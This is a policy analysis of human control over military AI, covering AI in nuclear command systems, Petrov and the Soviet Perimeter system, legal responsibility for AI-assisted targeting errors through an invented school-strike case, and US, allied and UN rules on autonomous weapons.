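The American statute protects the carrying out of a president's decision more than the information behind it. It says that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checking of orders and the principle that people must act to carry out the decision. A bill introduced in 2023 would have gone further by barring federal money for any nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control, but that Congress never passed it. A president can rewrite executive policy without Congress, so the Trump administration's position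 matters more than the wording it inherited. So far it has kept the 2022 formula. In October 2025, France, the United Kingdom and the United States restated that formula in their joint *Explanation of vote* (2025) and called it a long-standing commitment.

They were explaining why they had not supported a UN resolution on the same subject. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands human control and oversight of NC3 systems, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The resolution goes beyond the earlier commitments because it applies to the whole system and asks governments to explain how they will apply the principle. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare,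 2025) describes it as the Assembly's first attempt to deal with these risks.

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six nuclear-armed states voted against it (the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea), while China, India and Pakistan abstained. They gave different reasons:

- The three Western powers objected that the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI.
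- Russia considered it premature for the Assembly to discuss the matter before the nuclear powers had done so among themselves, according to RSIS.
- Pakistan wanted the text to cover risks outside NC3, and to recognise that nuclear states run these systems differently and disclose different amounts about them.

Voting against the resolution therefore does not mean supporting machines that launch missiles. But the reasons suggest that the nuclear powers would rather define human control themselves than let other states define it.

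Some supporters also had doubts. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), an unofficial transcript, the Swiss delegate regretted that the text does not address what is specific to human control of nuclear weapons, and wanted more on how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Egypt complained that the sponsors had given up much of their ambition in order to win over the nuclear states, which "still elected to turn their back".

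China's position on the launch decision is close to the American one, since Xi joined the 2024 affirmation, but China has not publicly extended it to the steps that inform the decision. Russia does not seem to have made a comparable promise. On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine of those states boycotted the conference, according to an Associated Press report published by WSB, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

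### Petrov in 1983

People who argue for human control of nuclear weapons often cite Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces. On the night of 26 September 1983, Petrov was the duty officer at a bunker near Moscow that received data from a new network of warning satellites. The system indicated that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Petrov, who had to brief his superiors, told them it was a false alarm. Ground radars later detected no missiles. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flames of rocket engines.

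Petrov later explained that a real first strike would have involved hundreds of missiles, not five, and that he did not trust the new system. He also said he had been far from certain. He interpreted the alarm using knowledge that did not come from the satellite data, about how wars start and the faults of new machines.

Petrov could not have launched anything, however. He assessed warnings, far below the leaders who could order a nuclear strike. A government could replace him with a program and still honour the understanding between Biden and Xi, as long as a human decided whether to launch. With a program in Petrov's place, the leader would have received a report of five incoming missiles that the computer rated as high confidence, and nobody would have said that it looked wrong. The 2022 statement would keep a human in Petrov's role if assessment counts as critical, but it wouldn't guarantee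 that person the time or the freedom to disagree.

The Petrov case is weaker evidence that people make good safeguards in general. His superiors might also have doubted a warning of five missiles, or waited for the radars, so a different report from him would not necessarily have led to war. Another officer might have passed the alarm on. Petrov's main argument would have been wrong if the United States had tried to kill the Soviet leadership with a few missiles before a larger attack. His decision became an argument for human judgment, but less than four weeks earlier, people in the same air defence forces had misjudged a Korean airliner that strayed into Soviet airspace and shot it down, killing all 269 people on board.

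A designer could also have programmed Petrov's rule into the computer, so that it treated any attack of fewer than, say, 50 missiles as doubtful. This would have worked that night, but it is harder to write down in advance every reason a sceptical officer might have to doubt an alarm.

### Perimeter

In the mid-1980s the Soviet Union began to operate a system called Perimeter, which Western writers often call the "Dead Hand". It was meant to ensure retaliation even if an American strike killed the leadership. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, and others have described roughly how it worked:

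1. In a crisis, the leadership could switch the system on.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes, shocks and radiation.
3. The system checked whether it could still communicate with the military high command.
4. If there had been explosions and the high command was silent, authority to launch passed to a small crew in a deep bunker.
5. The crew could launch special rockets that would fly across the country and broadcast the order to the surviving nuclear forces.

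By these accounts, Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version, but the leadership did not adopt it. Outsiders can't confirm how the system was set up at any given time. A Russian commander said in 2011 that it was still in service. It is not publicly known whether Russia has since added AI.

Perimeter shows how little a human decision can secure. The human crew could have refused to act, but they would have been underground and cut off from their superiors, with instruments indicating that their country had been destroyed and orders for what to do in that case. If the sensors had been wrong and a cable had failed, the crew would have had few ways of finding out. The leaders would have made the real decision earlier, when they switched the system on without knowing what would follow, much like the commander who signed the ten-day order for 400 radar hunters.

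Perimeter may also have made a launch on a false warning less likely. A Soviet leader who received an uncertain warning could have switched the system on and waited, knowing that retaliation would still follow if the warning proved true. Without it, the leader might have felt pressure to launch at once. Yarynich saw this as the system's main benefit, but no leader is known to have used it this way, so the benefit remains hypothetical.

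### Could automated retaliation make deterrence steadier?

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, argued in 2019 that the United States should consider a system of its own. Nuclear deterrence works only if an enemy expects retaliation after striking first. Hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles may arrive with so little warning that the president is dead or out of contact before making a decision, and an enemy might then hope to escape retaliation. Lowther and McGiffin proposed an AI-based system with responses the president would choose beforehand, so that killing the president would gain the enemy nothing.

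The argument is right that relying on one person with a few minutes to decide is a weakness. But it holds only if the system prevents more nuclear wars than it starts. Suppose the chance of a surprise attack on the leadership is one in 1,000 each year, and automated retaliation would halve it. The system would then prevent one attack every 2,000 years on average. If an accidental launch would be about as bad as the attack, the system would have to launch by mistake less than once every 2,000 years on average.

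Nobody could show that it meets this standard. Perimeter has apparently gone about 41 years without an accidental launch, but a system with a 2 percent chance of one each year, 40 times the rate the standard allows, would have a 44 percent chance of matching that record. The record is even less informative than that, because the Soviet leadership apparently meant to switch Perimeter on only in a crisis, and the system kept a human crew.

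Another difficulty is that an automated system deters only an enemy who knows about it. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it probably did little to deter the United States during the Cold War. Russia has been more open about it since. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, alluded to the system, also known as the "Dead Hand", during an online quarrel with Donald Trump. But the more an enemy knows about the sensors and conditions that trigger retaliation, the more easily it can block or deceive the system. A rival that considers the system unreliable might also become more nervous in a crisis and more tempted to act first.

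Defenders of automation could reply that it need not replace the president completely. A system might activate only after several nuclear explosions and a long silence, which would exclude errors like the one Petrov caught, when sunlight reflected off clouds was mistaken for missile launches. This would be an improvement over launching on a warning, because a nuclear explosion is much harder to detect falsely. But a machine would still determine how many people to kill without information about the war's cause or course, possibly after the surviving leaders on both sides had begun to look for a way to stop.

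The United States, Britain, France and Russia also make retaliation likely by keeping missiles on submarines that an enemy would struggle to find. A president who can rely on these submarines does not have to decide within 12 minutes, and can wait to see whether the warning was true. The remaining problem is how to give an order if the leadership is dead. Automation can help without deciding whether to launch, for example by finding a working route for a message through a damaged network. Until 1991 the United States kept rockets, much like Perimeter's, that could broadcast a launch order, but a person had to give the order first.

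Each new British prime minister writes a letter of last resort to the commander of every missile submarine, to be read if the government has been destroyed. Like a program's settings, the letter is a decision made in advance, and the prime minister knows no more about the future war than the person choosing those settings would. But a submarine commander can spend days listening for signs of a surviving government before opening the letter.

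## Who is answerable when harm follows from decisions at several levels?

A letter of last resort has one author, so it would be clear whose decision the submarine commander carried out. Most decisions about force involve many people, and AI adds more, including engineers who never see the war. If the regional headquarters in the coastal campaign destroys a school, people will want somebody to answer for it. Answering for it can mean explaining the strike, paying compensation, losing a post or going to prison, and each requires different proof.

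### The responsibility gap

The argument that nobody may be responsible for what AI does goes back to Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004). It has five steps:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could have acted otherwise.
2. The operator of an ordinary machine has this control because the manual describes what the machine will do. If the machine departs from the manual, its manufacturer is responsible.
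3. A machine that keeps learning while in use changes its own behaviour, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict it.
4. Neither of them therefore has enough control to deserve blame.
5. Society will not give such machines up, so it will face harms for which nobody is responsible.

Matthias gives the example of a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer may know that 97 percent of its lifts run almost perfectly, but Matthias thinks this statistic doesn't help assign responsibility, because it doesn't rule out any particular error.

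This seems too strict. People who take risks rarely know more than the odds of harm. A gunner, for example, can't say which shell will fall short. A commander who knows that 2 percent of a program's nominations are wrong, and still uses it, can answer for accepting that error rate. The third step also doesn't fit a model that changes only when its supplier updates it, because a person decided on each update, even if the commander may never have met them.

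Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, turns the gap into a case against autonomous weapons. He imagines an aircraft run by AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, perhaps because it calculates that guarding them would cost too much. He argues as follows:

1. A war is just only if somebody can answer for the deaths in it. Otherwise, an army treats its enemies like vermin, and their relatives never learn who killed them or why.
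2. The programmers are not responsible if they disclosed the weapon's limits, or if it has learned to act in ways they couldn't predict.
3. The commander is not responsible for the choices of a machine that really chooses for itself.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish a thing that can't suffer.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such a weapon.

Sparrow compares these machines to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but not mature enough to deserve full blame. He acknowledges that existing weapons are more like artillery, where the officer who orders the fire accepts the risk that shells will go astray. The third step of his argument therefore applies only to machines with far more independence than the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon requires. Sparrow also describes a pilot who destroys an aircraft because an AI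 display wrongly marked it as hostile. This problem can arise even when the machine has no reasons of its own, and a headquarters faces it when software proposes targets.

### Accepting, sharing and assigning responsibility

One reply to Sparrow is that people who knowingly accept a risk are responsible for what comes of it. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, discusses Captor, an American undersea mine from the late 1970s that launched a torpedo when it detected a sound it classified as a Soviet submarine. Captor could make mistakes, but naval commanders answered for where and when they laid it. Schieman argues that commanders must likewise use any morally limited weapon only where they can reasonably expect acceptable results. This works well as long as they can find out the weapon's limits.

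Schieman also argues that people can share responsibility without reducing anyone's part of it. Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq, murdered a family after telling his battalion commander and a psychiatrist that he wanted to kill Iraqis. Green's guilt does not lessen that of the leaders who left him armed. Sparrow worries that commanders might be blamed unfairly. Schieman answers "so much the worse for fairness", because nobody else is as well placed to prevent unlawful killing. That argument may justify removing a commander from their post, but it is a poor reason to imprison one.

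A person of high enough standing could also accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do, an arrangement Champagne and Tonkens call a "blank check" in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*. Relatives of those harmed would then know whom to question, and a minister who had to sign might study the test results more closely. But accepting blame in advance does not make a person guilty of a crime.

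The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller doubts that the accountability gap is new. Soldiers already kill civilians through honest mistakes that nobody is punished for, so in his view AI matters only if it widens the gap. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, replies that states should not accept the existing gap as inevitable. She also doubts that anyone can measure the difference AI makes, because militaries lack statistics on human targeting errors and because human and software errors are mixed together. People choose a program's training data, and the program then influences other people's choices.

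### Many contributors to one harm

At higher levels of command, responsibility is hard to assign mainly because many people each do something defensible, and less because a machine acts unpredictably. *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) examines American strikes that officials called mistakes, including one in Kabul in August 2021 that killed ten civilians, among them an aid worker and seven children. Bo quotes its description of how those involved can excuse themselves. The person who prepared the target may feel that the commander wanted a low casualty estimate, while the commander may believe that the information was good and the expected harm was within the limits, so everyone can blame the target file.

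Such excuses are sometimes true. A criminal court judges each person by what that person knew and intended, so it can't convict a commander by adding an analyst's knowledge to the commander's order. The organisation may have had all the information it needed without anyone in it having committed a crime.

Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), blames institutions for any gap in responsibility, since they choose how to divide the work and what to check. This is largely right about a headquarters that uses AI, because somebody decided who would receive which warnings. But blaming the institution doesn't identify the guilty person, and the officials who designed the procedure may have left years before the strike.

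### Command responsibility

Under command responsibility, a long-standing doctrine in military law, a superior can be criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) lists three elements of the doctrine in the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC): a superior with subordinates, knowledge, and a failure to act. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, adds that there must be an underlying crime.

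**The superior must have effective control**, which requires more than rank. It means the practical ability to prevent crimes, punish them or refer them to the authorities. The ICC considers, for example, whether the person could give orders and have them obeyed, discipline people or withdraw forces. Some lawyers argue that an autonomous weapon resembles a subordinate because a commander can withdraw it or confine it to an area. Spadaro answers that this is true of every weapon, and that nobody can discipline a machine or deter it with threats. The relevant subordinates are therefore people, such as planners, analysts and launch crews. A company's engineers will usually be outside the chain of command, even if their work affects every target on the list.

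**Knowledge or culpable ignorance.** Under the Rome Statute, a military commander is liable if they knew or should have known of the crimes. For a civilian superior, the prosecutor must show that they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. A general may thus be easier to convict than a minister who received the same report. Commanders often lack technical expertise, as Justice in Conflict points out, but that isn't always an excuse, because they have a duty to seek out reasonably available information.

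The superior must have failed to take the necessary and reasonable measures within their power to prevent or punish the crimes. For AI, these could include training operators, restricting where a system operates, demanding reports on its strikes or withdrawing it from use. Distance from the troops makes this failure harder to prove. In 2018, ICC appeal judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader whom the court had convicted over his troops' crimes in the Central African Republic. One reason was that the trial judges had given too little weight to the difficulties of commanding from another country.

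Command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate, so it usually doesn't apply when an AI system is involved. A machine can't commit a crime because it can't form the required intent. An operator who honestly believes that a school is a depot usually hasn't committed one either, so the operator's superior has no crime to answer for. Some lawyers think that the physical act, such as hitting civilians, should be enough to make the superior liable. Spadaro rejects this because it would make anyone nominally in charge a criminal for being careless or merely unlucky.

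### Direct criminal liability

Prosecutors can also charge a person for their own part in an attack. They have to show an act, the required state of mind and a causal link to the harm, and AI complicates all three. Gaeta's *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* examines who performs the act when an intelligent weapon attacks. According to Bo, Gaeta considers the answer unclear when the weapon fails. Tracing the cause may be impossible if nobody can explain why the software behaved as it did.

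The required state of mind is probably the greatest obstacle to criminal liability. The ICC generally requires intent and knowledge, and its appeal judges have read this to mean that the person must have foreseen the result as virtually certain. Suppose a commander approves 500 strikes and knows that 1 percent of such targets are misidentified. As with the 400 radar hunters, at least one mistake is almost certain, but the chance of a mistake in any particular strike is only 1 percent. A court that looked at each attack separately would probably find no intent.

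Other laws require a lower degree of fault. Additional Protocol I forbids "wilfully" attacking civilians, and under the ICRC's commentary this word includes recklessness, roughly meaning knowingly taking an unjustified risk. Hathaway and Khan find significant evidence that some so-called mistakes are criminally culpable. Bo expects prosecutors to focus on failures of supervision and whether people could foresee the risk. As of May 2025, she knew of no prosecution for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or AI-enabled targeting.

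If prosecutions happen, they may target the wrong people. Bo cites research on aviation accidents in which pilots remained responsible even though automated systems had taken over more of the flying. In a headquarters, the pilot's equivalent is the last person to press "approve", who may have had the least time and information of anyone involved.

### The state, the service and the voters

A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. A rule dating back to the Hague Convention of 1907 makes a state responsible for all acts of its armed forces. Spadaro notes that failing to take the required precautions before an attack is not in itself an international crime but can make the state responsible. This is useful when many people contributed to the harm, because a claimant could argue that the state had the correct information in one of its databases and could feasibly have checked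 it, without proving which officer should have looked. Wobma, Tolppa and Mačák, in *Symposium on Cyber, International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, report Marco Roscini's argument that states' obligation to ensure respect for the law extends to the design, testing and purchase of AI.

A state's legal responsibility for harm is hard to enforce because international courts generally need the state's consent to hear a case, and states are usually immune in one another's courts. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. In 1996, eight years after the deaths, the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, without admitting legal liability.

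Militaries can discipline people on less evidence than a criminal court needs, because carelessness may be enough. Filler gives the example of a navy captain who loses her command after a negligent collision while she was asleep, because she was responsible for preparing the crew to sail safely without her. In practice, discipline is less consistent. The American military itself decided whom to punish for two of its own mistaken strikes. It disciplined 16 people over the 2015 hospital strike in Afghanistan but brought no criminal charges, and it punished nobody for the Kabul strike.

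Political accountability doesn't require proof of a crime or even of personal fault. Legislators can question a minister, cut a programme or force a resignation, and voters can remove a government. These are the most suitable ways to judge decisions made above the level of junior officers, such as how many civilian deaths a campaign may risk. But the foreign civilians who suffer from those decisions can't vote, and voters need the facts before an election. The Pentagon's reported plan to withhold its Minab investigation until after the midterm elections would have denied them those facts when they voted.

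Political accountability matters most for the decision to go to war. The international crime of aggression applies only to people who can direct a state's political or military action. But a leader who attacked because software wrongly predicted an imminent invasion might lack the knowledge that the crime requires, since they believed they were acting in self-defence. The state might still have broken the law, and its legislature could still ask why the leader trusted the prediction.

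### One school and four decisions

Suppose that the headquarters uses a program that scores buildings from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to hold missiles.

1. In January, a planner sets the cut-off for nominations at 80. Tests show that 2 percent of the nominations above it are wrong.
2. In March, the company that supplies the program updates its model to find better-hidden missiles. Scores rise generally, and 6 percent of nominations are now wrong. The company's release notes advise customers to recheck their cut-offs, but the notes go to the office that manages the contract, which files them.
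3. A former depot that has been a school for six years used to score 74 and now scores 83. An analyst with 200 files to finish that day attaches an old record that says "military storage". The unit's procedure doesn't require analysts to check a record's date.
4. A general approves a list of 120 targets after the staff and a lawyer report that every file is complete. The next morning, a missile hits the school and kills 60 people.

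The school would have been spared if the cut-off had been higher, if the old model had still been in use, or if a current record or a recent photograph had been available. The update also raised the expected number of wrong nominations on the general's list from 2.4 to 7.2, and the general did not know this.

| Route | Who might answer | Evidence needed | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct criminal liability | Planner, analyst, general or company engineer | That the person knew it was a school or, under some laws, knowingly ran an unjustified risk | No conviction |
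| Command responsibility | The general and more senior commanders | A subordinate's crime, what the superior knew or should have known, and what they failed to do | Fails without a subordinate's crime |
| State responsibility | The state | What its agencies had on file, and which checks were feasible | A strong claim, but perhaps no court to hear it |
| Military discipline | The contract office, whoever wrote the procedure, the analyst and the general | Who received the release notes, what the procedures required and how much time people had | Reprimands, perhaps for the wrong people |
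| Political accountability | The defence minister and the government | A public account of the staffing, the pace of strikes and the rules on civilian harm | Depends on what becomes public |
| Civil claim against the company | The company | A defect in the model, or a failure to warn | Weak, because the company did warn |

The contract office seems to have the most to explain, although it had no part in choosing the target. The analyst is easier to blame because their name is on the file, but they followed the procedure and had less than three minutes for each file in an eight-hour shift.

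Small differences in the facts would change these results. If the analyst had noticed a playground and passed the file anyway to meet a quota, the analyst might have committed a crime. The general could then be liable too, for example if analysts had complained for weeks that quotas were forcing them to pass doubtful files and the general had done nothing. If an official in the contract office had understood the warning and hidden it to avoid a delay, a disciplinary case would be straightforward and a criminal case would be conceivable.

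### The double black box

Every result in the table depends on someone obtaining the evidence. That is difficult when government secrecy surrounds software that is already hard to understand, a problem Deeks calls the "double black box".

Government secrecy and the model's opacity each make the other harder to overcome. If the school's families asked why the building was on the list, the government could refuse to disclose that software had nominated it. Even if a legislative committee with security clearance learned this, officials might be unable to explain why the score rose from 74 to 83. In other fields, independent researchers could test the model on a thousand buildings and discover the change, but here they would have neither the model nor the pictures. Secrecy can also hide an agency's ignorance, because outsiders can't tell whether it is unwilling or unable to explain a decision.

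Filler fairly counters that commanders under stress have never been transparent either, and that software can record what it considered and rejected more faithfully than a tired officer remembers it. A log might show that the score jumped on the day of the update, which questioning the analyst would not reveal. But Filler distinguishes tracing a decision from holding someone to account for it, and a perfect log kept in a classified archive allows only the tracing.

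### The companies

Suppliers may add to the secrecy by treating their models and training data as trade secrets. They are also hard to hold liable. The ICC can try only natural persons, so it could charge an engineer or executive but not the company. Some countries, including the United States, allow the prosecution of corporations, but German criminal law does not.

Civil claims face obstacles too. Relatives of people killed by the USS Vincennes sued companies that helped build its Aegis combat system, but an American appeals court rejected the case in 1992 because the deaths arose from combat. American suppliers also have a defence if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them and the supplier disclosed the dangers it knew about. This defence makes less sense for a model that the company keeps changing than for a missile whose design the government had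 fixed, because the customer may not know how the new version differs.

A government can correct some of this when it buys the software. The contract could require the company to test each update against the customer's own cut-offs, keep old versions so that investigators can rerun a decision, and give those investigators access after an incident. In the invented case, the company would then have had to tell the headquarters that errors had tripled. The state would still answer to the victims, but it could recover its costs from a company that had broken the contract.

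### Naming the responsible officer

An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, suggests procedures to assign responsibility before a strike. In its hypothetical scenario, an Australian commander using an ally's model sees a confidence score of 0.94 and has ninety seconds to decide, including thirty for the legal adviser.

Under the proposed procedures, the operator would read out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model version and any doubts about its data, and the commander would acknowledge each. A second named person would have to approve riskier strikes. The lawyer would ask whether evidence from sources other than the AI shows that the target is lawful. A warning that the supplier had recently updated the model might have made someone look at the school again. With ninety seconds, though, the exchange could become a routine in which people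 sign without much thought. The Cove presents these procedures as untested ideas for units to try.

Naming a responsible officer helps only if that officer can change the result. At the coastal headquarters, one officer could be responsible for the cut-off, receive every notice of an update and have the authority to suspend nominations until new tests are complete. Another could be responsible for the accuracy of building records. The minister would sign for the limit on civilian harm, so that an analyst is not held responsible for a political choice. These assignments would make discipline fairer and political questions easier to ask, but an honest mistake would still not be a crime.

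### Miller's model

In *Command Responsibility* (2021), Miller, a US Army lawyer, would build accountability into the definition of meaningful human control by defining it as the control that commanders need to exercise responsible command. An autonomous weapon's design would have to let commanders understand its abilities and limits and explain them to their forces, restrict at least when and where it operates, and investigate effectively when it does something unexpected.

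The third and most distinctive requirement is that after an unforeseeable failure, the commander find out what happened and try to prevent a repetition. Miller accepts that a commander may be blameless the first time, as when a satellite-guided bomb goes astray through an unknown fault. But a commander who simply carries on can't call the next accident unforeseeable. If investigators can't explain the failure, Miller thinks the commander will probably have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it. Spadaro similarly argues that a first malfunction puts both operators and their superiors on notice. If the operators then knowingly continue, they may commit the underlying crime that command responsibility requires.

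This is a sensible way to narrow the gap, and it fits decision-support software as well as weapons, but speed and updates both weaken it. If a headquarters strikes 500 targets a day, 1 percent of them are wrong and an investigation takes 30 days, the force will make about 150 mistaken strikes before it learns the cause. Each new version of a model may also fail in a new way, so the commander could again excuse an accident as the first of its kind. The headquarters would have to pause the affected kind of nomination while it investigates, and test the model again after each update.

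Miller's model also can't remove the limits of criminal law. A commander may know that a program sometimes mistakes schools for depots without knowing that this building is a school, so a court that requires virtual certainty could still acquit everyone. If lawmakers made recklessness enough for a conviction, courts could punish commanders who ignore repeated warnings without punishing those who were merely unlucky. For the remaining mistakes, some lawyers favour making states pay for the harm without requiring victims to prove anyone's guilt. The families of the 60 people in the school could then receive compensation even if the investigation never found one person to blame.

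## Which rules cover AI above the tactical level?

Courts and compensation deal with harm after it happens, but governments also have rules meant to prevent it by controlling how armed forces test, approve and use AI. In the coastal campaign, the most detailed of these rules would apply to the radar hunter, but not to the software that scored buildings, drafted campaign plans and gave ministers a forecast.

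### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, last revised in January 2023, requires a senior review of most autonomous weapons. The radar hunter would need one. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to approve it. Before any unit received it, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman would have to approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition.

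These officials must verify, among other things, that the weapon finishes its attacks within the time and area its commanders intend, that its design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and that lawyers have reviewed it. By the second review, testers must have assessed it under realistic conditions, including enemy efforts to defeat it. The Department of Defense also requires a new review if a change to the algorithms, targets or environment takes the weapon outside its earlier approval. The update that tripled the building-scoring program's errors might therefore have triggered a review if the program had been part of an autonomous weapon.

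Four groups of weapons don't need the senior review, though they still have to meet the directive's standards for testing and training:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, by intercepting sudden or massed attacks
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects

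The two defensive exemptions cover only attacks on objects. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need, which Human Rights Watch considers a significant loophole.

CSIS has called the senior review "incredibly rigorous", but it is hard to say how it works in practice. According to Human Rights Watch, a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. The prospect of a review may have discouraged risky projects, or the exemptions may have covered everything the Pentagon wanted to build.

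The directive requires campaign commanders to use each weapon in a way that fits its design, testing and approval. If officials had approved the radar hunter for an empty coast, the commander who wanted to send 400 of them over villages would arguably have to seek approval again. The directive's only instruction about planning is that commanders should integrate the weapons into mission planning "as appropriate". It sets no rule on how many weapons one order may release, or how often someone must update the intelligence behind that order.

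The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and systems "that are not weapon systems". But its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions used to propose targets, such as cueing possible targets to an operator and ranking selected ones. If the building-scoring program ran on an armed drone, the Pentagon would have to test it against enemy deception and give its operators a readily understandable display. On a server at headquarters, the same program would probably be exempt from both requirements, even though it could influence a thousand strikes.

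### The 2026 debate over definitions

President Trump ordered an update to the directive in NSPM-11, a national security memorandum of June 5, 2026, which also requires the Pentagon to review the directive every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the new version should treat the software "kill chain", which connects the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. An article in Just Security recommends updating the existing definitions without overhauling them.

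CSIS's proposal would close the loophole for the program on the server, but software like Maven does many things besides targeting, and its makers update it often. If every update needed approval from three of the Pentagon's most senior officials, waivers would quickly become routine. A narrower rule could cover only the functions that nominate, rank or recommend targets, and require a new review only when an update changes their error rates by more than a set amount.

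The Pentagon might not need a new definition. The directive takes the meaning of "weapon system" from the department's dictionary, whose definition includes a weapon's related equipment. A lawyer could argue that this already covers a program that sends coordinates straight to a drone. The argument is much weaker for a program that only produces a list.

### The Pentagon's AI strategy and Congress

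The military AI strategy that Defense Secretary Hegseth issued in January 2026 does cover headquarters software, but mainly to speed up its adoption. In it, he judged moving too slowly to be riskier than using AI that doesn't behave quite as intended. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their models, and that the order implied the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

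NSPM-11 covers national security uses of AI in general. According to Small Wars Journal, the memorandum's aims include making AI reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Those aims would apply to the building-scoring program, but an officer could not use them to decide whether a 6 percent error rate is acceptable. The memorandum also makes commanders personally accountable for duties concerning censorship, ideological bias and surveillance. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, commanders must keep up with the rules on Americans' privacy and civil liberties. None of these duties would prevent a strike on a school in another country caused by an outdated target file.

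Congress has mostly required the Pentagon to report information. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* describes three such laws, which require the defence secretary to tell the defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09 and explain why, to report every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and to notify Congress of any waiver. These laws make it harder to weaken the directive quietly, but they don't let the committees block a change, and they too concern weapons. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 goes a little further by ordering the Pentagon to set up a team to assess AI models across the department. A Senate panel approved more rules on AI and autonomous weapons in 2026, but its approval does not make them law.

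The American policy that came closest to covering a whole campaign was the Pentagon's December 2023 instruction on reducing civilian harm. It was not about AI, but it applied to planning as well as individual strikes. The Pentagon has since cut the office that supported this work.

### Other armed forces

Britain's rules cover more of the AI used in headquarters. A 2024 Ministry of Defence directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, applies to all kinds of AI. It requires projects to assess ethical risks throughout a system's life, and each major part of the ministry to name a senior officer responsible for AI. Somebody would therefore have to assess the program that scores buildings as well as the weapon that hunts radars. However, the ministry checks its own work, and the directive sets no minimum time or evidence for approving a target.

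Australia issued a military AI policy in March 2026. Its 2019 paper for the UN talks had already treated control of autonomous weapons as more than the operator's job. The paper described a "system of control" that starts with law, design and testing, continues through training and mission planning, and ends with a review after the weapon's use. This system resembles the distributed control that Ekelhof describes, and has the same weakness if no one checks that the stages fit together.

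NATO adopted six principles for AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and the reduction of bias. They apply to any military use of AI, including the version of Maven that NATO bought in 2025 for the command that runs its operations. But the principles are so general that two staffs could follow them and still check targets very differently. Members also keep their own rules. If British and American officers worked on the same target list in the strait, British rules might require an ethical assessment of the software that has no equivalent under American rules.

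Less is known about China's rules, because it has not published any that show how its headquarters must check AI-proposed targets or plans. In 2018 China supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but few real weapons would meet its definition, which included only systems that nobody can stop once they have started. In a 2021 position paper that covered military AI more broadly, China called for humans to keep control of weapons. The European Union's AI Act does not fill such gaps in Europe, because it exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

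### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

A group of government experts has worked on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2017. Its draft text describes such a weapon as an integrated combination of weapons and technological components that can select and attack a target without human intervention in those tasks. The draft would require states to ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This phrase combines "judgement", the American term, with "control", the term most other governments prefer, and the amount of either required would depend on the situation.

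The draft is more specific about the limits that could provide this control. They include limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of the weapon's operation. A limit on scale is the most useful of these for a headquarters, because it would make the commander of the ten-day order justify the 400 munitions together, even if each would be acceptable alone.

The draft would have little effect on a headquarters that uses AI only to propose targets. The words "integrated combination" could cover software on a distant server, but only if the whole system attacks without human intervention. The system would fall outside the definition if an officer approved each strike, even after only ten seconds.

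The convention's review conference, which ended in Geneva on November 21, 2026, told the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. It did not agree to negotiate a treaty. According to Jurist, states will decide only after the drafting whether the instrument will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

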